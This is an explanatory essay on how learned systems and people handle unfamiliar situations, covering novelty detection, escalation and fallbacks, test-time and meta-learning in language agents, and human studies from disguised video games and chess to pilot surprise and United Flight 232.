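Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if new situations are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is new, and the detector flags 95 per cent of new cases and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million cases, it flags 95 of the 100 new ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 527.

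In general, if p is the share of cases that are new, t the share of new cases the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

Catching every new case would barely help, because only one alarm in 501 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or about one ordinary case in 10,500.

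The same detector is much more useful when many inputs change at once. If 8 per cent of the digits on French envelopes are crossed 7s and the detector catches 95 per cent of them, the share of digits that set off an alarm rises from 5 to about 12 per cent. No single alarm would be very reliable, but the post office could see within a day that its mail had changed.

### Measuring surprise inside a language model

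Researchers testing a detector for language models need inputs that are certainly new to the model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos.

They also trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of "features", much like the ones that researchers at Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features became active in one of the middle layers than for the same kind of text without typos. The autoencoder also reproduced the activity less accurately. Suresh and colleagues combined the two effects in one score:

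score = (reconstruction error)/s + Σ zᵢ·log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the typical reconstruction error on training text, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing, because log 1 is 0. One that was active 1 per cent of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, so rare features raise the score. The average score was 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half their words, and 600 for Shakespeare.

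The researchers compared this score with others using AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen text with typos gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. With typos in 80 per cent of words, their score reached 0.999 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.982. With typos in 20 per cent of words, the figures fell to 0.815 and 0.762. A measure based on how uncertain the model was about the text reached only 0.573.

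The choice of threshold also matters. The table gives the results for texts with typos in 80 per cent of words. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average for clean text. The last column applies the one-in-10,000 example to these results.

| Threshold | False alarms on clean text | Texts with typos missed | Real alarms if 1 text in 10,000 had typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 0% | 1 in about 1,500 |
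| 2 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1 in about 230 |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1 in about 90 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11.4% | 1 in about 24 |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more of the texts it was meant to catch. These results are for text so garbled that anyone would notice.

The score was also useful for choosing what to train on next. When the researchers trained the small model further on texts with typos, high-scoring texts improved it more than low-scoring ones, though the final loss differed by only about 3 per cent. A detector can therefore help engineers broaden the training by picking out the examples furthest from what the model already handles.

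In another experiment, the researchers used features to help a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions about error-filled speech transcripts. They adjusted the model so that its internal activity for a transcript resembled its activity for the clean text. Its accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49 to 58 per cent, but its accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60 to 68 per cent, so most of the gain may have come from something other than better handling of unfamiliar input.

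### A zero and a letter O

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that better scores cannot, in general, detect every kind of novelty. The paper calls detection learnable if some method, given enough ordinary examples, gets as close as one likes to the best possible detector, whatever the new cases turn out to be.

The first obstacle is overlap, when the same input could be either familiar or new. If the digit reader starts to receive British postcodes, which contain letters, a handwritten O may look exactly like a 0. The best detector accepts such shapes if nearly all of them are zeros and flags them if nearly all are letters. But the training examples are all digits and are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which detector is better, however many we have.

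Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when no input is both familiar and new. However many examples engineers collect, a new kind of input could lie in the gaps between them. For the standard neural networks they analyzed, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The digit reader has a finite number of possible images, but the number is too large for the guarantee to have practical value.

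In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that similar impossibility results hold for AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, so choosing a better threshold doesn't solve the problem.

The theorems still allow detectors that work under particular conditions. For example, detection is learnable when the new inputs are all clearly different from the familiar ones, as photographs of textures are from the digits a machine was trained to read. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analysed the case where every new input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training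 examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests partly because the test data have convenient properties like this.

But somebody has to know τ, or at least that there is a gap. A crossed 7 is close to an ordinary 7, and a road under a foot of water can look much like a wet road. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different purposes rather than expect one to work everywhere. Designing them again requires some idea of what the new cases will be like.

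### Whom to ask, and when to stop

Detecting an unfamiliar situation doesn't determine what the system should do next. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5 per cent of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 91 to 86 per cent. In most cases, its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Waymo's car in San Antonio also detected the water before driving into it.

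According to Garov and Chaudhuri, the simplest response is to detect the unfamiliar case and leave it unclassified. Someone else then decides, which engineers call escalation. If a wrong answer costs W and a person's help costs H, the system should refer the case whenever its chance of being wrong is more than H/W. For example, if a misdirected letter costs the post office £2 and having a clerk check a digit costs 10p, the digit reader should refer any digit with more than a 5 per cent chance of error. However, the rule depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of error, and that estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs.

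Escalation suits the post office well because an envelope can wait in a tray. It gets harder as the number of alarms grows. Suppose a company handles a million cases a day with the detector for which one alarm in 527 is real. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the company needs about 104 people working eight hours a day, and each of them will find roughly one real alarm a day. They could easily fall into the habit of approving everything. Alarms may also arrive together, as Waymo's requests for help did when San Francisco lost power.

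A lack of time can limit remote help even more than a lack of staff. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet a second. If a remote worker needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car travels about 950 feet before it gets an answer, so it must act on its own in the meantime.

A machine that detects an unfamiliar situation usually switches to a fixed fallback, such as stopping. But no fallback is safe everywhere. A sorting machine can stop at any moment, while a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding. Engineers can write a list of fallbacks for a car, such as pulling onto the shoulder if it is clear and otherwise slowing down in the lane. The car then has to recognise whether the shoulder is clear, so part of the learned system must still work in the situation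 that triggered the fallback.

A rule for stopping, such as stopping for a police officer, must also cover when to start again. Deciding when to restart was the problem behind Waymo's recall over police hand signals, which covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Engineers can sometimes apply a written rule before the system gets into difficulty. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxi?* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes one example, Waymo's limit on driving in areas where flash floods might occur. A rule like this can use weather reports and a map, so the car doesn't have to judge the depth of water. The drawbacks are that service is lost and that the method needs a warning sign somebody can check in advance, such as heavy rain before a flood. A car has no comparable warning that someone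 is about to light a firework in the next junction.

### Learning while in use

The last approach is to let the system learn from the new situation itself. A language model can do this from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose someone invents an operation, writes that 3 ◇ 4 = 10, 5 ◇ 1 = 11 and 2 ◇ 2 = 6, and asks for 4 ◇ 3. A good model can work out that ◇ means "double the first number and add the second" and answer 11. Its parameters stay the same, but the examples are part of its input, so they affect how it computes the answer.

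Learning from examples in the conversation works best when the model already has the skills that the new task combines. The ◇ puzzle, for example, needs only doubling and adding. But in Sharma and Chopra's test with obscure programming languages, three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point. The learning also disappears when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves notes.

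In test-time training, a program does change the parameters, using examples of the task at hand. Suppose the doubling model, with w = 2, has been calculating parking charges of £2 an hour and moves to a car park where one hour costs £3 and two hours cost £6. The error on these two examples has a slope of 5(w − 3). With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, so w goes from 2 to 2.25, then to 2.44, and to 2.94 after ten steps. The changed model would be wrong at the old car park, so engineers may prefer to change a copy and discard that afterwards.

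This method produced the 2024 improvement on the ARC puzzles, where each puzzle comes with a few solved examples, but many new situations come without them. A self-driving car that encounters a lit firework for the first time has no examples of similar fireworks paired with the right manoeuvre.

When nobody can supply right answers but a program can check them, the system can try many solutions and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same model are seldom independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Making use of a failed attempt is a separate skill, which researchers have tried to train.

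### Three tries at the same puzzle

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get better at learning new tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, separately with each method.

In ordinary training, the model made 24 separate attempts at each task. In meta-training, it made eight series of up to three attempts, so both methods could use the same number of attempts. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and started again from the same initial position, with its earlier moves and reflections in the prompt. Its parameters changed only during training, so in the tests it could learn only from this text.

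The two methods also gave credit differently. In meta-training, the first attempt earned

r₁ + 0.6·r₂ + 0.36·r₃

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. A first attempt that failed but prepared the way for success on the second therefore earned 60 per cent of the later reward instead of nothing. This made it worthwhile to spend the first attempt finding things out.

The researchers tested the models on Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, on Minesweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table compares meta-training with the best ordinary method.

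| Task | First try, ordinary | First try, meta | Within three tries, ordinary | Within three tries, meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Extra tries hardly helped the model with ordinary training. It solved 41.6 per cent of Sokoban puzzles on the first try and only 44.1 per cent within three tries. If each try had an independent 41.6 per cent chance of solving any puzzle, it would have solved about 80 per cent within three. The meta-trained model gained much more from its second and third tries, though it did worse than the ordinary model on the first try in Minesweeper and Webshop.

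The reflections seem to have mattered more than a complete record. In all three tasks, the meta-trained model did better when the prompt included only its reflections than when it also included all its earlier moves. In Minesweeper, for instance, it solved 80.5 per cent of games within three tries with reflections alone, compared with 74.4 per cent with both.

Jiang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, to test whether the skill carried over. They trained models on four types of chore and left two other types out.

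| Type of chore | In training? | Prompting only | Ordinary training | Meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | Yes | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine an object in the light | Yes | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean an object and place it | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat an object and place it | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool an object and place it | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
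| Pick up two objects and place them | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

On the chores held out of training, meta-training raised success by 23 and 14 percentage points over ordinary training. But on average both models still did much worse on these chores than on the familiar ones. Average success fell from 83 to 47 per cent with ordinary training and from 94 to 66 per cent with meta-training.

The new chores also closely resembled the old ones. Cooling an object is like heating one, but with a different appliance, and placing two objects means repeating a familiar chore. The researchers claim only that the method generalises to harder tasks of the same kind or to fairly similar ones. Meta-training also took about twice as long, because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. The experiment used a very small model by current standards, so the gains might be larger or smaller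 in a leading one.

### When there is no second try

In Minesweeper, a player who clicks on a mine loses the game but learns where the mine is. After a loss, Jiang and colleagues' model played again with the mines in the same places. Proofs can be retried in the same way. If a proof checker rejects an attempt, only computing time is lost, and the next attempt at the same theorem can avoid the faulty step.

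If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which is four when p = 0.2. Losing four games before solving a fifth does little harm, but nobody would accept four crashes for learning to cross a flooded road. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel also can't return the patient to the initial condition, so the second attempt starts with a patient who is bleeding.

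In two of its three tasks, the meta-trained model traded some success on the first try for more success later. That is a good trade in a game with three tries, but exploration can do more harm than good when the first error may be irreversible, as it may be for a car entering a flood.

Engineers can make more of a machine's trials reversible. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files, so a bad change leaves the originals intact, though it can't take back an email it has sent. A car can edge forward and back up if the road ahead is blocked. Engineers can also use what they learn from one car's accident to update the rest of the fleet, but that doesn't undo the harm to the people in the first car.

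Before taking an action that can't be undone, a system can try several plans in a simulator and carry out only the best one. Its mistakes then happen in the simulator, where they do no harm, provided the simulator accurately models whatever is new about the situation.

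## How well do people cope without relevant experience?

A person who meets a flooded road for the first time doesn't get a second try either. Defenders of learned systems often argue more broadly that people without relevant experience also do badly. This is hard to test because experimenters can't remove what adults already know. Instead, psychologists have disguised tasks to make that knowledge useless, or given skilled people a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form.

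### A video game in disguise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, dodges a pink monster and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They asked players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal. They also made disguised versions with the same layout and shortest route. They recruited a different group of 120 people online to play each version.

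| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As in the 4.7-minute version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
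| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the average time to about three minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. Recognising a key and a door gives a player most of a plan, and without that the player has to experiment. The decoys hurt performance more than the misleading pictures did, because players could no longer rely on the very general assumption that objects that stand out are worth visiting.

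Players explored almost at random when all the visual clues were masked. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average covers only the people who finished, it understates the difficulty.

To check whether the disguises simply made the games harder for anyone to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar disguises. The program did about as well with most of them as without, but needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think it needed the extra actions because its convolutional network had a built-in bias towards visual similarity. Most of the disguises therefore stopped people from using knowledge that the program lacked.

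People still had a large advantage over the program. In another pair of small games, they needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with strange ones. The program needed about 4 million with either, some 600 times what people needed with the strange pictures. People may have been better learners, but they also still knew about gravity, arrow keys and the fact that games have goals, and the experiment can't show how much each of these advantages mattered. The program also used a learning method from 2017 and started from nothing, whereas a current language model has trained on a huge amount of text before it plays its first game.

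Knowledge can also mislead. The researchers made a tiny game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Chess pieces on random squares

Researchers can study this by giving experts a task to which their experience doesn't apply. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, who then set up the pieces from memory. When the positions came from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner.

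Chase and Simon concluded that the master relied on remembering familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and not on a better memory in general. A random board has few of these groups.

The result came from only three players, and later work corrected it. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed newer experiments and found that strong players usually do remember random positions better than weak players, though their advantage is much smaller than with real positions. This is probably because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few small ones on almost any board.

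Remembering a position is also different from playing it well. In 2009, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't. In their own openings, they performed about as well as players rated one standard deviation (roughly 200 points) higher. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76 per cent. Outside their speciality, the experts considered more moves but looked less far ahead at each. They played considerably worse without the specific experience, but were still strong players.

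### The general and the tumour

People can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weak rays would do nothing to the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

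Some people first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. He can't send his whole army down one road, so he sends small groups down many roads, and they arrive together. Pressbooks' *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a chapter in a psychology textbook, gives rounded results from this study and a later one by the same researchers.

| What people had | Share who solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
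| The puzzle alone | 10% |
| The story first | 30% |
| The story first, then a hint to use it | 75–92% |

Ten people in every 100 would have solved the puzzle without the story. Taking the lower figure for the hint, the story could have helped about 65 more, but without the hint it helped only about 20. So more than two-thirds of the people who could have used the story failed to notice that it applied, although they had just read it. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped.

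In 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to use the idea without a hint if they had read two such stories instead of one. Two stories about different subjects probably make it easier to separate the shared principle from details like soldiers and roads. But in a similar experiment in 1986, Spencer and Weisberg found that changing the setting between the stories and the puzzle was enough to remove the benefit.

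### From one skill to another

The soldiers and the rays at least share a solution. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, review the evidence on memory exercises and find almost no improvement in thinking in general, which people often hope to get from such exercises or from chess lessons. People improve greatly at the exercises they practise, but not at very similar ones they haven't practised. Thalmann and Schulz suggest that practice carries over when two tasks use the same mental representations. For example, a flute player who takes up the piano already knows the notes.

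Giovanni Sala and Gobet reached a similar conclusion about chess and music lessons in 2017. Some studies found that the lessons improved children's schoolwork or reasoning, but studies that gave the comparison group another new activity found almost no benefit.

Schooling may be an exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. IQ tests partly resemble schoolwork, so the gain isn't purely transfer to distant subjects. Still, a year of school covers a much wider range of material than a month of memory drills, and broad experience may help with new tasks where narrow practice doesn't.

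People can also generalise well from very little. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment by Marcus and colleagues in which seven-month-old babies heard syllables in a pattern such as A-B-A and recognised the same pattern in new syllables. In another experiment, adults learned one rule that followed a straight line and another that repeated in cycles, and they were very accurate the first time they had to add the two together.

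The same preference for simple rules can make people worse than rats at categorizing new pictures. In one experiment, rats and people learned to sort pictures into two categories. When a single feature decided the category, both did well on new pictures. When they had to weigh two features together, they learned the training pictures equally well, but people did much worse on new ones and the rats did not. Thalmann and Schulz think that people rely too heavily on rules, even where no simple rule works.

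### Practised emergencies in unpractised forms

Laboratory puzzles may not tell us much about professionals doing the job they trained for. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways.

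*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the emergencies as a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots practise all three regularly. Geven's explanation was that the usual drills don't teach pilots to recognise an emergency, because the pilots already know which one is coming.

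In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise more directly, using the same emergency with and without surprise. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot should lower the nose first, even if the aircraft has also begun to roll. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, heard a briefing on the official recovery procedure and practised in a simulator.

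Each pilot then faced an identical stall twice, and the researchers told him when to expect only one of them. Before the other, they said that the next part of the experiment was about illusions of movement, and just as the stall began they asked him to look away and rate how sick he felt. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
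|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and far enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, the pilots first responded after 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall and after 4.1 seconds when they did not, though some of the delay was probably because they were looking away. Every pilot recovered safely, and they lost an average of only about 190 feet more height when surprised. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, which suggests that the practice was too short. Landman and colleagues say that full training might have protected them from the effects of surprise.

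The surprised pilots had relevant experience, as they had practised recovering from stalls shortly before. One said that he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. He was much like someone who has read about the general but doesn't connect the story with the tumour.

*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* also tested airline pilots with a surprise stall, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure from their briefing. In a later simulator experiment, however, pilots who had practised unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who had practised predictable ones. The CoinRun agent also coped better when its training included a few levels with the coin in an unusual place.

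### A new driver's first month

Unlike pilots in a simulator, new drivers face real danger. In 2003, Anne McCartt and colleagues reported that about 5.3 per cent of the newly licensed American teenagers they studied had their first crash in the first month, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in each of the next eleven months. The risk was highest in the first 500 miles.

Daniel Mayhew and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia that year. Crashes fell from roughly 120 per 10,000 new drivers in the first month to about 70 in the seventh. The Canadian rates are lower mainly because they came from official records, while the American teenagers could also report minor crashes the police never heard about.

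Teenagers can't mature enough in six months to explain such a fast improvement. Practice is a more likely cause, perhaps together with new drivers' choices about where and when to drive. The figures therefore support the claim that inexperienced people do worse, but almost 95 per cent of the American teenagers got through their worst month without a crash.

Most of the situations they met must have been new to them as drivers. A learner might have 50 hours of supervised driving, but a 17-year-old has also been awake for about 90,000 hours, and has spent many of them crossing roads, riding in cars and watching what other people do. When a ball rolls into the street, he can expect a child to follow it even if he has never driven past a ball before.

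### Flight 232

United Airlines Flight 232 is the best-known example used to argue that people can improvise. On 19 July 1989, the fan of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight, and fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces that steer the aircraft and raise or lower its nose. The designers had thought losing all three systems so unlikely that there was no procedure for it.

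The crew found they could still steer a little with the two remaining engines. Giving the right engine more power than the left turned the aircraft left, which countered its tendency to roll to the right. Adding power to both raised the nose, but the nose then rose and fell in slow waves that were hard to stop. AirlineGeeks' *30 Years Later* (2019) describes the help they got from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger. He worked the throttles while the others dealt with the remaining controls, the radio and the preparations for landing.

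They flew like this for about 44 minutes and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft touched down much too fast, dropping at about 1,600 feet a minute, and broke up. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died and the other 185 survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, later asked other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, to attempt the same landing in a simulator. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the pilots could keep the aircraft in the air, but landing at the right place and speed was largely a matter of chance. The investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway, and that pilots could not usefully train for such a landing.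 They judged that the crew had done far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

Unlike the crew, the simulator pilots knew what was wrong before they started. Their failure suggests that the crash landing had more to do with the state of the aircraft than with a lack of practice. It also means that some of the 185 survivors probably owed their lives partly to luck.

The crew had never practiced flying without hydraulics, but they had a lot of related experience. The captain, Al Haynes, had nearly 30,000 hours of flying time, over 7,000 of them in the DC-10. He later said the four men in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them. Like any DC-10 pilot, they knew how the aircraft responded to its engines. The NTSB also credited United's training in cockpit teamwork, which the airline had run for about a decade.

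Fitch may have had something closer to direct practice. He later said he had tried flying with the throttles alone in a simulator after a Japan Airlines 747 lost its hydraulics and most of its tail fin in 1985. The 747's crew kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people.

People remember Flight 232 because it went so much better than anyone expected, so we can't judge from it how often improvisation works. But another crew managed a similar feat in 2003, after a missile hit their cargo plane near Baghdad and destroyed all its hydraulics. The three of them landed it on a runway using only the engines, and all survived.

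### What "without experience" can mean

In the 1950 paper that proposed a child machine, Turing divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Nobody in these cases lacked all three. The game players lost some visual clues, the new drivers lacked practice at the wheel, and Haynes's crew had never flown without hydraulics, but the teenagers had nearly two decades of other experience and everyone else had more.

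Some knowledge seems to appear very early in life. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which two-month-old babies expect an object to move as one connected whole. Babies start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. Players struggled most when a disguise kept them from using the knowledge that appears earliest.

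This doesn't prove that people are born with an idea of objects, because a two-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had about 480 hours to look at things. Other animals give clearer evidence that evolution can provide a working skill. A foal usually stands within an hour or two of birth, with no chance to practise on solid ground first.

However, evolution can't have given the brain detailed instructions for every situation. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list one by one. Inheritance probably gives people senses, drives, ways of learning and a tendency to notice some things more than others. This resembles the architecture and training method that engineers choose for a machine. Turing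 made the same comparison when he likened the structure of his child machine to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

Inheritance and ordinary life give an adult some relevant knowledge in almost any situation. A passenger who had to take over from Haynes would not have known how the throttles affected a DC-10, but would still have known that the ground was dangerous, that the runway was the place to aim for and that someone on the radio might help. "Without experience" therefore has to mean without practice at a particular kind of task, and how badly a person does depends heavily on how much of their other knowledge still applies.

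## Does human weakness with novelty answer the objection?

In 1950, some of Turing's opponents argued that the human mind was superior to machines, citing a theorem that he had helped to prove. According to the theorem, any digital computer, however much storage it has, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits, and that people make too many mistakes of their own to gloat over a machine's. A person who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly has also shown superiority only to that machine, because another may be able to answer it.

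That exchange was about logic, but Turing took a similar view of learning. He expected any machine that draws general conclusions from examples to go wrong occasionally, as people do. As an example, he wrote that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

### What the reply establishes

Defenders of learned systems can argue that failure in unprecedented situations is no special reason to reject them, because inexperienced people also fail in such situations.

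Both premises are broadly true, and the argument defeats one version of the objection, which holds that a system must handle every new situation correctly before anyone can use it. That standard is wrong because it would also bar every pilot and surgeon from working.

The conclusion is stronger than this, however. The premises would still be true if people failed in one new situation in a hundred and machines failed in fifty in a hundred. Even equal failure rates wouldn't establish the conclusion, because the failures could differ in cost. Suppose a company's couriers and its delivery robots each mishandle 10 per cent of unfamiliar addresses. A puzzled courier rings the office, which costs £2, while a robot leaves the parcel on the wrong doorstep, which costs £40. The average cost per unfamiliar address is then 20p for the couriers and £4 for the robots.

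The reply that humans also struggle with novelty depends on facts it leaves out: how much experience people and machines each need, whether they notice when a situation is beyond their ability, how bad their errors are, whether many of them make the same error at once, and how fast someone can correct those errors.

### Five hundred hours in America

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) that people and other animals cope with the unforeseen much better than machines do. The researchers find it hard to imagine that a self-driving system trained only on American data could drive in Britain without further training. People regularly do this, "albeit with visceral discomfort".

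They give no crash figures for these drivers, so the example shows that people manage it but not how safely. A tourist also has help that a system trained only on driving lacks. Somebody can tell her to keep left, which changes how she uses everything else she knows about driving.

The British company Wayve has tested the opposite move, from Britain to America. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that a system trained in Britain lagged when it first drove in America. Its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data, and another 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that this brought the system close to its British level, and that the data took eight weeks to collect. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour drives for about 430 hours. The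 system therefore needed more than a year's worth of ordinary driving, 500 hours in all, to adjust to a change that tourists have to cope with on their first day.

These figures support what Lehman and colleagues say about the first attempt, although the gap closed quickly. They come from Wayve, and we can't work out from a multiple how often a supervisor had to take over. The system later did three times better on arrival in Germany than it had on arrival in America, which Wayve attributes to more varied training. But by then the system had learned to drive on the right, as Germans do, so Germany was a smaller change.

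Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a more ambitious trial, in which one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of them (14 per cent). Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, repeats a later claim of more than 500 cities. Driving in a strange city without training there is therefore less far-fetched than Lehman and colleagues suggested. However, people supervised the 10,000 hours of driving on the 90-city tour, and Wayve's account omits how often they intervened.

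### Concepts and correlations

In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues draw on AI and cognitive science to explain why people need so few examples. They argue that people form sparse concepts, which they can combine or carry over to another subject by analogy. Someone who knows what a parent is can learn "grandparent" as the parent of a parent, and can then apply it to any family. Statistical learning systems, including language models, instead learn patterns and probability distributions, which can extend some way beyond the training data but fail on tasks too far from it.

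The article scores three families of AI method on ten properties. Statistical methods get a plus for correct inference and for handling large, complex data, but a minus for learning from a few examples, robustness to shifts, and combining known parts in new ways.

The scoring allows no partial marks, so a language model that learns well from a few examples in its prompt still belongs to a family of methods marked with a minus. The article's view of people is also rather generous. In the experiment with the general and the tumour, most people who could have used the analogy didn't notice it without a hint. Ilievski and colleagues also attribute people's quick learning partly to lifelong experience, so a person who learns a new task from three examples is drawing on earlier experience too. They didn't test people and machines on the same tasks, so the Neuroscience News headline *Why Humans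 Adapt Faster Than AI* is stronger than the article's own claims.

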